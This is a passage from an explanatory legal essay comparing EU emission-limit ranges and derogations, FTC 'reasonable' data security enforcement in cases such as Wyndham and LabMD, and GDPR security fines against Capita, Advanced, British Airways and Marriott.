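Article 15(4) of the 2010 directive allowed a regulator to set a weaker limit than the range if meeting the range would cost disproportionately more than the environmental benefit was worth. The disproportion had to result from the plant's location, local environment or technical characteristics, so an operator's poor finances did not qualify. The regulator had to record its reasons in an annex to the permit and reassess them whenever it reviewed the permit. The weaker limit could not exceed the directive's own maximum, so a derogation for the coal plant above could have raised its limit from 150 to 200 at most.

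IMPEL's *Implementing derogations from BAT AELs*, a report by the European network of environmental regulators, treats derogation as an exception to the general expectation that permits stay within the range. By the late 2010s, regulators had granted derogations to only a tiny share of the roughly 50,000 installations under the directive, but that was before the conclusions for power stations took effect. The low number is also weaker evidence of strictness than it seems, because an operator who can meet the lenient end of a wide range doesn't need a derogation.

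In a 2023 case about Maritsa East 2, a lignite power station in Bulgaria, the Court of Justice held that a regulator must refuse a derogation that could contribute to a breach of the EU's air quality limits. The regulator must take other sources of the same pollutant into account when assessing this.

### Poland v Commission

Poland, which generated most of its electricity from coal, voted against the 2017 conclusions and then challenged them directly, which it could do because they were a binding decision. The French banks could not directly challenge the European Banking Authority's guidelines.

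Poland's successful argument concerned the vote. The EU had changed its rules on qualified majorities in 2014, but until 31 March 2017 any member state could ask for a vote under the old rules, which gave each country a fixed number of votes and required 260 in favour. Poland asked on 30 March, and the Commission refused because the committee would not meet until 28 April. The conclusions passed under the new rules with the support of 20 of the 28 states, which represented 65.14% of the population against a threshold of 65%.

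In *Poland v Commission* (2021), the General Court held that a request made by the deadline was enough, even if the vote took place later. Otherwise a state could never be sure of using its right in the last weeks before the deadline, and the Commission could defeat a request by choosing the date of the meeting. The votes in favour fell short of the threshold under the old rules, so the Court annulled the decision. It did not consider Poland's other arguments, including its claims that the limits for nitrogen oxides, mercury and hydrogen chloride were disproportionate and rested on incorrect and unrepresentative data.

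The annulment had little practical effect. The Court kept the conclusions in force for up to twelve months while the Commission replaced them, because removing them suddenly would have harmed the environment and left regulators and operators unsure which limits applied. The European Environmental Bureau (EEB), a federation of campaign groups, pointed out in *EU air pollution rules for Large Combustion Plants remain valid* that the deadline of 17 August 2021 also stood. Member states backed a replacement, according to Agence Europe's *Emissions from large combustion plants, Commission has adopted a new decision* (2022). The replacement, Implementing Decision 2021/2326 of 30 November 2021, contains the same technical conclusions. It relies on the forum's opinion of October 2016, so nobody had reopened the technical work.

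Incorporation thus gave Poland a right to insist on the correct procedure. But the judgment left open how closely a court would examine the numbers, which matters more to an operator who thinks a range is wrong.

### The 2024 revision

By 2024 the EU had concluded that regulators were using the least strict end of the ranges too readily. The preamble to *Directive (EU) 2024/1785 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) states that this had jeopardised environmental protection and discouraged the best performers from going further. Two identical coal plants in neighbouring countries could lawfully have had yearly limits of 65 and 150.

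The revised article 15(3) requires the regulator to set the strictest limit that the particular plant can achieve with the best available techniques. The operator must assess the whole range and analyse whether it could meet the strict end. If our coal plant could reach 90, a permit allowing 150 would now be unlawful, although 150 is within the range. In 2010 the EU reduced the regulator's discretion by making a range binding, and in 2024 it partly reversed direction by putting an open-textured duty back inside that range. The regulator must judge what each plant can achieve, and it depends on the operator's own assessment to do so.

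Derogations, now in article 15(5), are harder to obtain. Regulators must reassess them at least every four years and may not grant any that could put environmental quality standards at risk. The Commission must also adopt a common method for comparing costs with benefits. For the most serious infringements by companies, the maximum fine must be at least 3% of annual turnover in the EU. People whose health suffers because an operator broke the national rules gain a right to compensation. The revision extends the directive to large battery factories, to mines for certain metals and to more pig and poultry farms. The climate duties of states and companies still come mostly from sources other than this directive.

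The main change, the "strictest achievable" rule, will take effect slowly for existing plants. It generally applies only once the regulator updates a plant's permit, either after new conclusions published since 1 July 2026 or after certain other reviews, and by 1 September 2036 at the latest. Some coal plants will close before it applies to them.

Member states had to write the revision into national law by 1 July 2026. The law firm Linklaters reported that a significant number had not done so by the middle of the year, and that several were still drafting or consulting. In December 2025 the Commission had published an "Environmental Omnibus" to simplify environmental law, which gave governments a reason to wait. Because a directive is addressed to states, a regulator generally cannot enforce a new duty against operators until national law imposes it.

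### Results, and who supplies the data

Emissions of sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and dust from Europe's large combustion plants have fallen steeply since the mid-2000s. It is hard to tell how much of this the permits achieved, because many coal plants closed or ran less over the same period due to carbon prices, competition from gas and renewables, and national decisions to give up coal. The EEB, a campaign group, projected that the 2017 conclusions could save more than 20,000 lives a year by cutting pollution from coal plants alone.

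Costs vary widely between plants. A catalyst is a large investment, and a station running all year can spread it over far more electricity than one running for a few weeks. According to the conclusions, there may be economic obstacles to fitting one at plants that run between 500 and 1,500 hours. An average cost for the whole industry would therefore be of little help to a regulator judging whether a particular limit is reasonable.

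The evidence of uneven use is firmer, because the EU's own legislators accepted it. Besides the problem with the ranges, they noted in the 2024 preamble that authorities assessed compliance in different ways and that many penalties were too low to deter violations. Binding numbers did give outsiders a definite standard to compare permits with. *Background briefing on 2017 LCP BREF transposition for coal-fired power plants* (Schaible and Kovacevik, 2020) explained to campaigners how to use the new standards against individual plants. Under the 1996 directive, campaigners could have complained only that a regulator had given a guidance document too little weight.

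A more basic objection is that operators supply the data that define the standard. The plants in the exercise are not a random sample, so the limits could be too lenient or too strict. An operator with an unusually clean plant has little reason to volunteer it, since the result may be a tighter limit for every plant the company owns. Data from mediocre plants would then make the range too lenient. Poland complained of the opposite, that unrepresentative data had made the limits too strict.

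The usual reply is that nobody else has the data. Figures from working plants also show that a limit is achievable, which a laboratory estimate would not. Permits require operators to monitor their emissions and report to the authorities at least once a year, so national officials can compare the figures a company sent to the bureau in Seville with those it reported to them. Campaigners and governments have seats in the working group, and governments have the final vote. This is a good answer to the worry about false data but a weaker one to the worry about missing data, because an official can check a plant's figures only if the plant is in the sample or somebody thinks to add it.

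The 2024 revision may make it harder for outsiders to check what companies report. Only the Commission and public officials who have signed a confidentiality agreement now receive commercially sensitive information in its original form. Other participants normally receive it anonymised, which makes it difficult for a campaigner to notice that a company has left out its best plant. But the revision also creates a centre to collect and analyse information on innovative techniques, and the Commission must take the centre's findings into account. This should make the process less dependent on what existing operators choose to report.

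Governments can weaken a standard as well. In a position paper on the 2017 conclusions, the EEB (2017) complained that pressure from Greece, Spain, the United Kingdom and, to a lesser extent, France had significantly weakened the requirements for liquid fuels, especially for large diesel engines on islands. Poland, which wanted weaker limits for its coal plants, also challenged the special treatment of island engines, but the General Court did not rule on that argument.

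## The Federal Trade Commission and "reasonable" data security, from 2002

US data security law has no equivalent of the EU's emission ranges. Health care and finance have their own federal rules, but most other companies are subject mainly to section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" and does not mention computers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection and competition agency, has used section 5 against companies with poor data security since 2002 and has settled almost every case.

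### How a competition law came to cover hacking

In 1914 Congress prohibited "unfair methods of competition". The Third Circuit's *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015) recounts that a Senate committee had considered listing the unfair practices but decided against it because businesses could always invent more. Courts then read the phrase as protecting competitors but not consumers, so in 1938 Congress added a ban on unfair or deceptive practices.

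In the 1970s the FTC tried to use its power over unfair practices to restrict advertising to children, and Congress responded by briefly refusing to fund the agency. In 1980 the FTC explained in a non-binding letter to two senators how it would limit its use of that power, and in 1994 Congress put the core of the letter into the statute. The FTC may now call a practice unfair only if the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

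The FTC brought individual data security cases instead of writing a general regulation. It could in theory have written one, but a 1975 law makes it hold hearings with cross-examination, among other steps, before it can issue most rules under section 5, and it had long since stopped trying to issue such rules.

### Holding companies to their privacy policies

The FTC based its early cases on companies' own promises. The drug company Eli Lilly ran an email service that reminded people to take their medication, including the antidepressant Prozac. In June 2001 an employee announced the end of the service in a message that showed all 669 subscribers' email addresses to every recipient. Lilly's privacy statements had promised confidentiality. In a settlement announced in January 2002, the FTC alleged that this promise was deceptive because Lilly had not taken appropriate steps to keep it, such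 as properly training and supervising the employee.

Later that year the FTC settled with Microsoft over Passport, a service for logging in to many websites with one account. Microsoft had said it protected users' information with powerful security. The FTC alleged that this was false, but did not allege that anyone had stolen data. Microsoft agreed to run a comprehensive security programme and have an independent professional assess it every two years.

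The FTC still brings such cases. In 2020 it alleged that the video-call company Zoom had advertised end-to-end encryption while keeping keys that could let it access customers' meetings. Two commissioners dissented from the settlement because they thought it did too little for consumers, according to the privacy blog PogoWasRight. States have since brought similar claims about AI companies' statements on safety.

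In 2005 the FTC went further in a case against BJ's Wholesale Club, a chain of membership stores. Thieves had used customers' card details to make millions of dollars in fraudulent purchases. The FTC alleged that BJ's had left card data unencrypted, kept it longer than necessary and failed to secure its wireless networks. It called the poor security itself an unfair practice, so it did not need to identify a broken promise. BJ's settled, and from then on even a company that had promised nothing about security had to provide "reasonable" security.

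### Settlements read as case law

Lawyers looked to the FTC's complaints and settlements to learn what "reasonable" required. In *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy*, Solove and Hartzog (2014) argue that these had become the functional equivalent of common law, the rules that judges build up by deciding cases. The FTC had issued more than 170 privacy-related complaints. Of the 154 they reviewed, all but six had accompanying settlements, and only one case had produced a judicial opinion.

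Companies had good reasons to settle. They usually paid nothing and did not have to admit wrongdoing, whereas a court case would have been expensive and might have set a bad precedent. In return, they accepted an order that often lasted twenty years, and each violation of it carried a penalty of up to $16,000 at the time.

Solove and Hartzog acknowledge that a settlement does not bind other companies and that the FTC is not strictly required to follow its earlier settlements. They base their argument on how the FTC and law firms used them. The FTC published its complaints and orders so that similar companies would take notice, and its staff cited earlier ones in internal memoranda. Law firms analysed each settlement for their clients. Over time, the complaints came to form a fairly detailed list of bad practices, such as storing data in plain text, leaving a website open to common attacks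 and never testing a product's security. The FTC's interpretations also influenced state law, since many states tell their courts to consider them when applying their own consumer protection statutes.

Critics replied that a set of settlements is not common law. *FTC Process and the Misguided Notion of an FTC "Common Law" of Data Security*, published by the International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, argues that the FTC's process differs so much from ordinary litigation that it probably produces different rules than courts would have developed. A judge hears both sides and explains why the losing argument failed, while a settlement records only what the agency alleged and the company accepted.

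The FTC's choice of cases makes this worse. David Vladeck, a former head of its consumer protection bureau, told Solove and Hartzog that staff would not bring a close case. This was fair to the companies, but the settlements therefore describe obviously poor security and give little guidance on where reasonable security ends. In its complaints, the FTC also tended to list several failings that were unreasonable "taken together", without saying whether any one would have been enough.

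Congress has drawn a similar distinction by letting the FTC seek penalties from a company that knowingly engages in a practice the FTC has condemned in an order against someone else. The statute excludes consent orders, and these settlements are consent orders. Solove and Hartzog are right about how lawyers behave, and their account resembles Parrillo's findings on why firms follow guidance. But lawyers' behavior does not show that a court would hold a company liable for departing from a settlement it never signed.

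### Wyndham and fair notice

The hotel company Wyndham was the first to take the fair notice argument to a federal appeals court. According to the FTC's complaint, hackers broke into its systems three times in 2008 and 2009, took card details from more than 619,000 customers and caused at least $10.6 million in fraud losses. At one hotel, the user name and password for remote access were both "micros", the name of the software's developer. Wyndham asked the court to dismiss the unfairness claim, arguing in part that the FTC had never told companies which security measures the law required.

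The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the argument in August 2015. Judge Thomas Ambro wrote that the notice a company is due depends on who is interpreting the law. If a court is deferring to an agency's reading, the company is entitled to know that reading with "ascertainable certainty", because an agency may choose a stricter reading than a judge would. If the court is interpreting a civil statute itself, notice is sufficient if the company could reasonably foresee that a court might find its conduct unlawful.

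Wyndham had harmed its own case by insisting at least seven times that no FTC rule or decision on data security deserved deference. Ambro accepted this and concluded that Wyndham was therefore entitled only to the lower level of notice. The Supreme Court ended deference to agencies' readings of statutes in *Loper Bright*, so other companies may now be entitled only to that lower level too, even if they never argued against deference.

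The statute met the lower standard, in Ambro's view, because it requires companies to weigh the probability and size of the harm that consumers would suffer at a given level of security against the cost to consumers of improving it. This is close to Learned Hand's formula in the case of the absent bargee. Some cases would be hard to decide, but not Wyndham's, because the FTC had accused the company of using no firewalls at all at critical points in its network, rather than weak ones. After the second attack, Ambro wrote, it should have been "painfully clear" to Wyndham that a court could find against it.

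The FTC's non-binding documents had a secondary role. In 2007 the agency had published *Protecting Personal Information*, a guide that recommended businesses use firewalls, strong passwords and encryption, and plan for breaches. The FTC did not state in the guide that section 5 required any of these. Ambro held that the guide could still have helped Wyndham to foresee that its security might fail the test. He used it only as evidence of what a company could have known, rather than of what the law required.

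He treated the earlier complaints in the same way. A table in the opinion sets the FTC's 2006 complaint against CardSystems, a payment processor, beside the complaint against Wyndham, and every allegation in the first has a close counterpart in the second. But he agreed with Wyndham that the consent orders were "of little use" for working out what section 5 specifically required. He also conceded that it might be unfair to expect companies in 2008 to have read such documents. When the judges asked whether the FTC had ever told the public to consult them, its lawyer could give no example. The decision therefore only partly supports Solove and Hartzog, because it treated the complaints as warnings and not as precedents.

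The ruling came before any trial, so no court decided whether Wyndham's security was unreasonable. The company settled in December 2015 and agreed to have its security audited every year under the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, a private standard that the card companies had created (FTC, 2015). If it obtained the required certificates without misleading the auditor, it would count as complying with the order's main requirement, a comprehensive security programme. Ropes & Gray's *Wyndham and FTC Agree to Consent Order Ending Data Security Breach Litigation* (2015) describes this as the first safe harbour in an FTC data security order, though the firm had represented Wyndham and had reason to present the outcome favourably. The settlement made a private standard part of a federal court order and allowed an auditor to determine whether the company met it.

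### LabMD and the order to be reasonable

The FTC lost its next major case because its order lacked that precision. LabMD was a small laboratory that tested samples for cancer. Around 2005, someone installed LimeWire, a program for sharing music and videos, on its billing manager's computer, against company policy. The manager's documents folder was open to other users of the file-sharing network and contained a file with the personal details of 9,300 people. Tiversa, a security company, downloaded the file in 2008 and tried to sell LabMD its services, falsely claiming that the file was spreading across the internet. LabMD refused, and Tiversa later arranged for the FTC to receive the file.

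An administrative judge at the FTC dismissed the case against LabMD because the agency had not shown that consumers had suffered, or were likely to suffer, substantial injury. The commissioners overruled him in 2016. They ordered the company, which had by then stopped operating, to maintain a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information and appropriate to its size and activities. The FTC had used similar wording in its settlements for years.

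In the Eleventh Circuit's *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), Judge Gerald Tjoflat assumed, without deciding, that LabMD's negligent security was an unfair practice. He nonetheless set the order aside because nobody could enforce it. He imagined what would happen if the FTC accused LabMD of disobeying:

1. The FTC tells a court that LabMD's programme lacks a measure, *x*, and is therefore not reasonably designed.
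2. LabMD's expert testifies that a reasonable programme does not need *x*. The FTC's equally qualified expert says that it does.
3. The order does not mention *x*, so the judge has no basis for choosing between them. The FTC cannot prove a violation by clear and convincing evidence, the standard for contempt of court.
4. If the judge orders LabMD to adopt *x* anyway, he has rewritten the order at a hearing that was meant only to enforce it. The FTC can come back later and ask for *y*, then *z*, and the court ends up managing the company.

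The objection to this reasoning is that courts routinely choose between experts on reasonable care, as a jury did over Trimarco's glass door. Tjoflat's answer is that an order serves a different purpose from a negligence verdict. A verdict compensates someone for past harm, while an order governs a company's future conduct and exposes it to penalties, then up to $41,484 for each violation or day of violation. A company that has already lost a case under a vague statute should at least learn from the result what it must change. This is a persuasive argument against the order, but not against the statutory duty of reasonable security. Tjoflat also indicated that a narrow order, requiring LabMD to stop employees from installing unauthorised programs, might have been enforceable.

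*Wyndham* and *LabMD* are therefore compatible. A company can be sued under a vague duty if it could have foreseen that a court might find its conduct in breach, but any order that follows must be specific.

### More specific orders, 2019 to 2025

Mondaq's *11th Circuit Sides With LabMD in Challenge to FTC Data Security Enforcement* suggested that the decision might lead the FTC to put more detail into its orders. In January 2020 Andrew Smith, then head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, wrote that the agency had rewritten its data security orders during 2019, partly because of *LabMD*. The new orders required specific safeguards, such as annual staff training, access controls, encryption and systems for installing software updates. They also required outside assessors to identify the evidence for their conclusions and senior managers to certify compliance each year.

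Later orders went further. Drizly, an alcohol delivery service, lost the data of about 2.5 million people after a hacker obtained an employee's login details. Under the FTC's order, which became final in January 2023, the company had to delete data it did not need and require multi-factor authentication, which the British regulator faulted Advanced for omitting. The order also bound the chief executive personally. If he became the majority owner, chief executive or a senior officer responsible for security at another company that collected data on more than 25,000 people, he would have to make sure it had a security programme.

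In 2025 the FTC completed a settlement with GoDaddy, a web host with millions of customers, after several breaches between 2019 and 2022. The order requires GoDaddy to use multi-factor authentication for employees and contractors who use its hosting tools, and to offer customers a form of it that does not depend on a telephone number. In December 2025 the FTC announced a proposed settlement with Illuminate Education, a school software company. A hacker had used the login details of an employee who had left three and a half years earlier to reach the data of more than ten million students. The proposed order would require the company to delete unnecessary data and publish a schedule for how long it keeps the rest.

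These orders bind only the companies named in them. For other companies, they are more useful as soft law than the older orders, because a company can more easily check whether it uses multi-factor authentication than whether its programme is "reasonably designed". But the newer orders still include a general duty to maintain a security programme, and a company could raise Tjoflat's objection if the FTC tried to enforce that duty alone.

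The FTC has turned some of the same measures into binding rules where Congress gave it an easier procedure. Its Safeguards Rule covers financial businesses outside banking, such as mortgage brokers and car dealers that arrange loans. The rule originally required little more than a written programme with reasonable safeguards, but the FTC amended it in 2021 to require encryption and multi-factor authentication, with limited alternatives. Most of the new duties took effect in June 2023. A car dealer can now break the rule by omitting these measures, but the FTC can still only use section 5 against a clothing shop that omits them.

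### M.D. Anderson and the words of the rule

A specific rule also carries a risk for the regulator, because a court will apply the words as written. In 2012 and 2013, employees and a visiting researcher at M.D. Anderson, a public cancer hospital in Texas, lost two USB drives and had a laptop stolen. The devices were unencrypted and together held information on almost 35,000 patients. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) fined the hospital $4,348,000 under the security and privacy rules for health data. After the hospital went to court, HHS conceded that it could not defend a fine of more than $450,000.

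The Fifth Circuit's *University of Texas M.D. Anderson Cancer Center v. HHS* (2021) set aside the whole fine, for four reasons:

- The rule required the hospital to implement "a mechanism" to encrypt patient data. The hospital had a written policy requiring encryption, and it gave staff a device for the purpose and trained them to use it. Three unencrypted devices showed that the mechanism had failed, not that it did not exist.
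- HHS had also charged the hospital with disclosing the data. Judge Andrew Oldham held that disclosure means an act that makes information known to someone outside the organisation, and HHS could not show that any outsider had received it.
- HHS had imposed no penalty on another hospital, Cedars-Sinai, after a burglar took an unencrypted laptop with data on more than 33,000 patients. It gave no adequate reason for the difference.
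- The statute capped penalties for this level of fault at $100,000 a year for each type of violation. HHS had applied a cap of $1.5 million.

Oldham's reading of "a mechanism" is generous, because a hospital could satisfy it with a policy that many of its staff ignore. A patient would expect more from an encryption rule. But HHS had chosen the words, and Oldham told it to propose a different rule if it wanted one. In January 2025, HHS proposed making encryption and multi-factor authentication mandatory, with limited exceptions.

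HHS cited the hospital's internal plans for stronger encryption as proof that its existing measures were inadequate, much as courts used internal records against Pretty Polly and SeaWorld. Oldham, however, called it irrational to infer from a wish to do more that the hospital had done nothing. The hospital's written policy even helped its defence, because the rule required a mechanism to exist but set no standard for how well it worked.

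Solove and Hartzog conceded that past settlements do not formally bind the FTC. But under the Fifth Circuit's reasoning about Cedars-Sinai, a company facing a penalty can cite an agency's lenient treatment of others and demand an explanation. For an agency that works mainly through settlements, earlier outcomes may therefore be more useful to defendants than to the agency.

### Safe harbours for following a framework

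Some legislatures have tried to give companies more certainty by naming the frameworks they can follow. Ohio was the first state to do so for data security in general. Its Data Protection Act of 2018 gives companies a defence to tort claims, such as negligence, alleging that their failure to use reasonable security caused a data breach. To qualify, a company must have a written cybersecurity programme that "reasonably conforms" to a listed framework. The list includes NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, the ISO 27000 standards and the controls published by the non-profit Center for Internet Security. Companies subject to federal rules on health or financial data can rely on those rules instead. The payment card standard counts only if the company also conforms to another listed framework.

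The company has to prove that it qualifies. Its programme must suit its size, resources and activities and the sensitivity of its data, and when a framework changes, the company has a year to comply with the new version. The defence does not apply to breach-of-contract claims or to FTC actions. Ohio's legislators also wrote that they were not setting a minimum standard, so a plaintiff should not be able to use the act against a company that follows no framework.

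Other states copied the idea but varied the reward:

| State | In force | What a qualifying company gains |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 2018 | A defence to tort claims over a breach |
| Utah | 2021 | A similar defence, lost if the company ignored a threat it knew about |
| Connecticut | 2021 | No punitive damages, unless it was grossly negligent or worse |
| Iowa | 2023 | A defence similar to Ohio's |
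| Texas | 2025 | No punitive damages, for businesses with fewer than 250 employees |

Texas bases the requirement on a business's size. A business with fewer than twenty employees needs little more than password rules and staff training, while one with a hundred or more must follow a full framework. Florida's legislature passed a broader protection in 2024, but Governor Ron DeSantis vetoed it, saying it could leave consumers' data less secure.

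Congress chose a weaker incentive for health care. A law signed on 5 January 2021, nine days before the *M.D. Anderson* decision, requires HHS to consider whether an organisation had "recognized security practices" in place for at least the previous twelve months. These include NIST's guidance and practices that HHS developed with the health industry. HHS may respond by reducing a fine, ending an audit early or softening the terms of a settlement. It cannot increase a fine because an organisation lacked them. The law doesn't guarantee any particular reduction, so it is not a safe harbour in the strict sense.

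There is little evidence that these laws have protected anyone. No company appears to have won a reported decision on Ohio's defence in the eight years since it took effect. The federal law is harder to judge, because HHS does not normally state in its published settlements how much an organisation's security practices reduced the amount.

The state laws may be useful despite the lack of decisions. Many lawsuits over data breaches end early because the plaintiffs cannot show a real injury or the company settles. A plaintiff's lawyer may accept less from a company with a plausible defence. But the design of the defence also discourages companies from using it. A company usually cannot prove conformity at the start of a case, when doing so would save the most money, because the court has not yet heard evidence. To prove it later, the company must give the plaintiffs detailed records of its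 security, including the weaknesses that let the hackers in.

The words "reasonably conforms" are also hard to apply, because NIST's framework describes outcomes, such as managing who has access to systems, and leaves each organisation to decide how far to go. It has no pass mark and NIST does not certify anyone, so two experts could disagree about whether a company reasonably conformed to it, just as Tjoflat's imaginary experts disagreed about *x*. Wyndham's settlement avoided this problem because an independent auditor could certify the company against the card industry's standard. A legislature could do the same by accepting a certificate as proof, but it would then have to trust the auditors, whom the companies choose and pay.

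## Data protection fines and the meaning of "appropriate measures", 2018 to 2026

European regulators can fine a company for a first failure to keep data secure, which the FTC usually cannot do. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 25 May 2018, and the United Kingdom kept its own version after leaving the EU. Both contain the same open-textured security duty, and regulators have relied heavily on non-binding technical documents to decide who has broken it.

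### What article 32 requires

Article 32 covers controllers, which decide why and how to use personal data, and processors, which handle data on a controller's behalf. Both must take technical and organisational measures that give "a level of security appropriate to the risk". In choosing them, they have to consider:

- the state of the art;
- the costs of implementation;
- the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing;
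- how likely and how severe the risks to people's rights and freedoms are.

Article 32 of the GDPR lists measures such as encryption and regular testing, but requires them only "as appropriate". It has no formula like Learned Hand's for combining factors such as cost and risk, and no "gross disproportion" test like the one for British employers.

Under article 32(3) of the GDPR, an organisation may use its adherence to an approved code of conduct or certification scheme "as an element by which to demonstrate compliance". This is weaker than the presumption that a harmonised standard brings. It also covers only codes and schemes approved under the GDPR, so a certificate for ISO 27001, the international standard on managing information security, does not automatically qualify.

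Article 5 repeats the duty of security as a basic principle, and breaching it carries higher fines. In the UK, the maximum fine is £8.7 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover for breaching article 32 alone, and £17.5 million or 4% for breaching the article 5 principle, whichever is higher in each case.

### The Bulgarian tax agency

In July 2019 Bulgarian media revealed that hackers had broken into the systems of the National Revenue Agency. The data of more than six million people had appeared on the internet. One of those people sued the agency for 1,000 leva, about €510. She feared that someone might misuse her data, blackmail her or even kidnap her. A court in Sofia dismissed the claim, partly because she had not proved that the agency had failed to take security measures.

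On appeal, Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court referred the case (C-340/21) to the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU). The resulting judgment, *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), was the CJEU's first specifically on the GDPR's security requirements, according to the case note *A Closer Look at the GDPR's Security Requirements* (2024). The CJEU held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that the measures were inadequate, because the GDPR requires organisations to manage risk, not eliminate it.

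But when someone claims compensation, the controller has to prove that its measures were appropriate. The national court must examine them concretely, by identifying the risks of the particular processing and deciding whether the measures, as actually implemented, suited those risks. An expert's report is not always necessary, and may not be enough. The Court also held that a person's fear that their data will be misused can itself be damage for which they may claim.

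Advocate General Giovanni Pitruzzella, the Court's adviser in the case, had said that a court should weigh the interests of the people affected against the controller's economic interests and technological capacity, according to SCL's *Advocate General says that unlawful access to personal data by third parties*. He added that the court could take codes of conduct and certification into account.

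Under the ruling, both sides can use non-binding guidance. A controller has to prove that its security was appropriate, and published guidance is the obvious benchmark. The claimant can cite the same guidance to show what is missing. But the judge has to examine the actual measures, so whether the controller followed a checklist does not decide the case on its own. UK courts may take account of the judgment but do not have to follow it, because it came after the UK had left the EU.

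### What the British regulator held against Capita and Advanced

The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, explains its fines in long penalty notices. Its largest recent fine for poor security went to Capita, an outsourcing company that administers more than 600 pension schemes. In October 2025 the ICO fined the parent company £8 million and its pensions subsidiary £6 million over the theft of data on about 6.6 million people.

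The attack began on 22 March 2023, when an employee's computer downloaded a malicious file. Security software raised a high-priority alert at 08:00. By 12:21 the attacker was using an administrator account with wide powers over the network. Capita's security team did not isolate the computer until 18:07 on 24 March, 58 hours after the alert, and by then the attacker had other ways in. The attacker took almost a terabyte of data on 29 and 30 March, then locked Capita out of its systems with ransomware on 31 March.

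The table lists the failings the ICO found at Capita and at Advanced, the health software supplier it fined in March 2025, and each company's response. A penetration test is a simulated attack, and patching means installing security updates.

| Failing | Main documents cited | Company's answer | ICO's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capita: administrator accounts could reach too much of the network | NCSC guidance of 2018 and 2020, Microsoft guidance, CIS Controls | The attacker could move only where links between parts of the network allowed it, and other controls existed | The attacker got round those controls and compromised eight domains |
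| Capita: no penetration tests of the affected systems, and findings from other tests not shared | CIS Controls, NCSC guidance, ISO 27001 | It ran 139 tests in a year and scanned the affected units. A federated business could not analyse all the reports together | Scans do not replace tests, and Capita's own policy required staff to send every report to a central office |
| Capita: slow response to alerts | CIS Controls, ISO 27001 and 27035, NIST guides, NCSC framework | The one-hour target was internal, and software had stopped the malicious process at once | Internal targets are relevant, and the computer stayed connected to the network |
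| Advanced: no regular scanning for software flaws in its health-care systems | NCSC advice, ISO 27002 | It supplied penetration test reports that included some scanning | Those tests were infrequent, and Advanced regularly scanned its corporate network |
| Advanced: unreliable patching | Cyber Essentials, ISO 27002 | It had done some patching | It could not show that it had patched the affected server |
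| Advanced: no multi-factor authentication on one remote-access system | Citrix and NCSC guidance, Cyber Essentials, ICO guidance | Customers would resist it | It had no evidence of this, and resistance would not excuse the omission |

The dispute over alerts shows that a regulator can hold a company to its own target when guidance doesn't set a specific one. The ICO conceded that no standard specified how quickly a company must respond to each kind of alert, and that the documents used only words such as "quickly" and "timely". It therefore relied on Capita's own target, which was to respond to 95% of high-priority alerts within an hour. Since November 2022 Capita had done so for less than 30%, and it often had only one analyst on a shift.

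Capita objected that the target was deliberately ambitious, appeared in no contract or regulation, and was not a matter for the ICO. The ICO replied that it had to assess organisational measures, which include internal ones. It also looked up the response times that 16 other security services advertised on a government purchasing website. The times ranged from 15 minutes to four hours and averaged just over one hour.

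Capita had a point, because companies will set lower targets if a demanding one leaves them worse off than having none. Advertised times are also weak evidence of what security teams achieve. Neither problem affected the result, because 58 hours would have missed all 16 targets. The ICO used Capita's target mainly to show that the company understood why speed mattered.

Security certifications did little to help either company. Capita was accredited under ISO 27001, yet the ICO cited parts of that standard against it. Advanced held Cyber Essentials Plus, the audited version of a government-backed scheme, for its corporate network but not for the health-care systems that the attacker entered. In both cases, the ICO recorded that no approved GDPR code of conduct or certification was relevant.

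### Settlement and the size of the fine

Capita, like Advanced, settled and agreed not to appeal, so no tribunal has tested the ICO's use of these documents in either case. It had already conceded in June 2025 that its security was inadequate, and argued mostly about money. It had good reason to, as the successive figures show:

| Stage | Capita | Advanced |
|---|---|---|
| Fine first proposed | £45 million | £6.09 million |
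| After the ICO had considered the company's arguments | £20.3 million | £3.85 million |
| After settlement | £14 million | £3.08 million |

The ICO's formula had produced a fine of £58.1 million for Capita. The ICO then cut this by 65%, citing the company's finances, its admission of liability and the effect of both fines falling on the same corporate group. It also mentioned its duty to consider economic growth. When so much of a fine is negotiable, a company gains little by arguing about whether NCSC guidance describes the law.

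Capita made an argument similar to Wyndham's about fair notice. The ICO had published its guidance on calculating fines in March 2024, a year after the attack, and Capita said that the earlier policy was too vague to be lawful. The ICO replied that the factors it must consider had been in the legislation since 2018 and that the new guidance only explained how it applied them. That reply is reasonable about the fine, but it doesn't explain how a company should have known which security documents would count.

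### Multi-factor authentication, from advice to expectation

Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, shows how a recommendation can become almost a requirement. The 2016 Citrix advice described it as likely to be mandatory for remote access, and the NCSC's 2018 advice covered all users of cloud and internet-connected services.

In the summer of 2018, an attacker used the login details of a supplier's employee to enter British Airways' network through Citrix remote-access software, without needing a second factor. The attacker then stole the details of more than 400,000 customers. The ICO fined the airline £20 million in October 2020, having first proposed £183 million. It listed multi-factor authentication among the measures that could have prevented or limited the attack, and found that none of them would have been excessively expensive or difficult.

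In the same month, the ICO fined the hotel company Marriott £18.4 million for failings such as poor monitoring of privileged accounts. Attackers had been inside the systems of Starwood, a hotel group, since 2014, and Marriott bought the group in 2016. There was the same gap in multi-factor authentication, which did not cover every account that could reach payment card data. The ICO made no finding against Marriott on this point because two outside assessments under the payment card industry's standard had reported that multi-factor authentication was in place.

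Marriott's assessments therefore protected it better than ISO 27001 certification protected Capita, even though the assessments were wrong. They described a particular control, and Marriott could reasonably believe them. A certificate for a company's general security management system does not give the company reason to believe that a particular control works.

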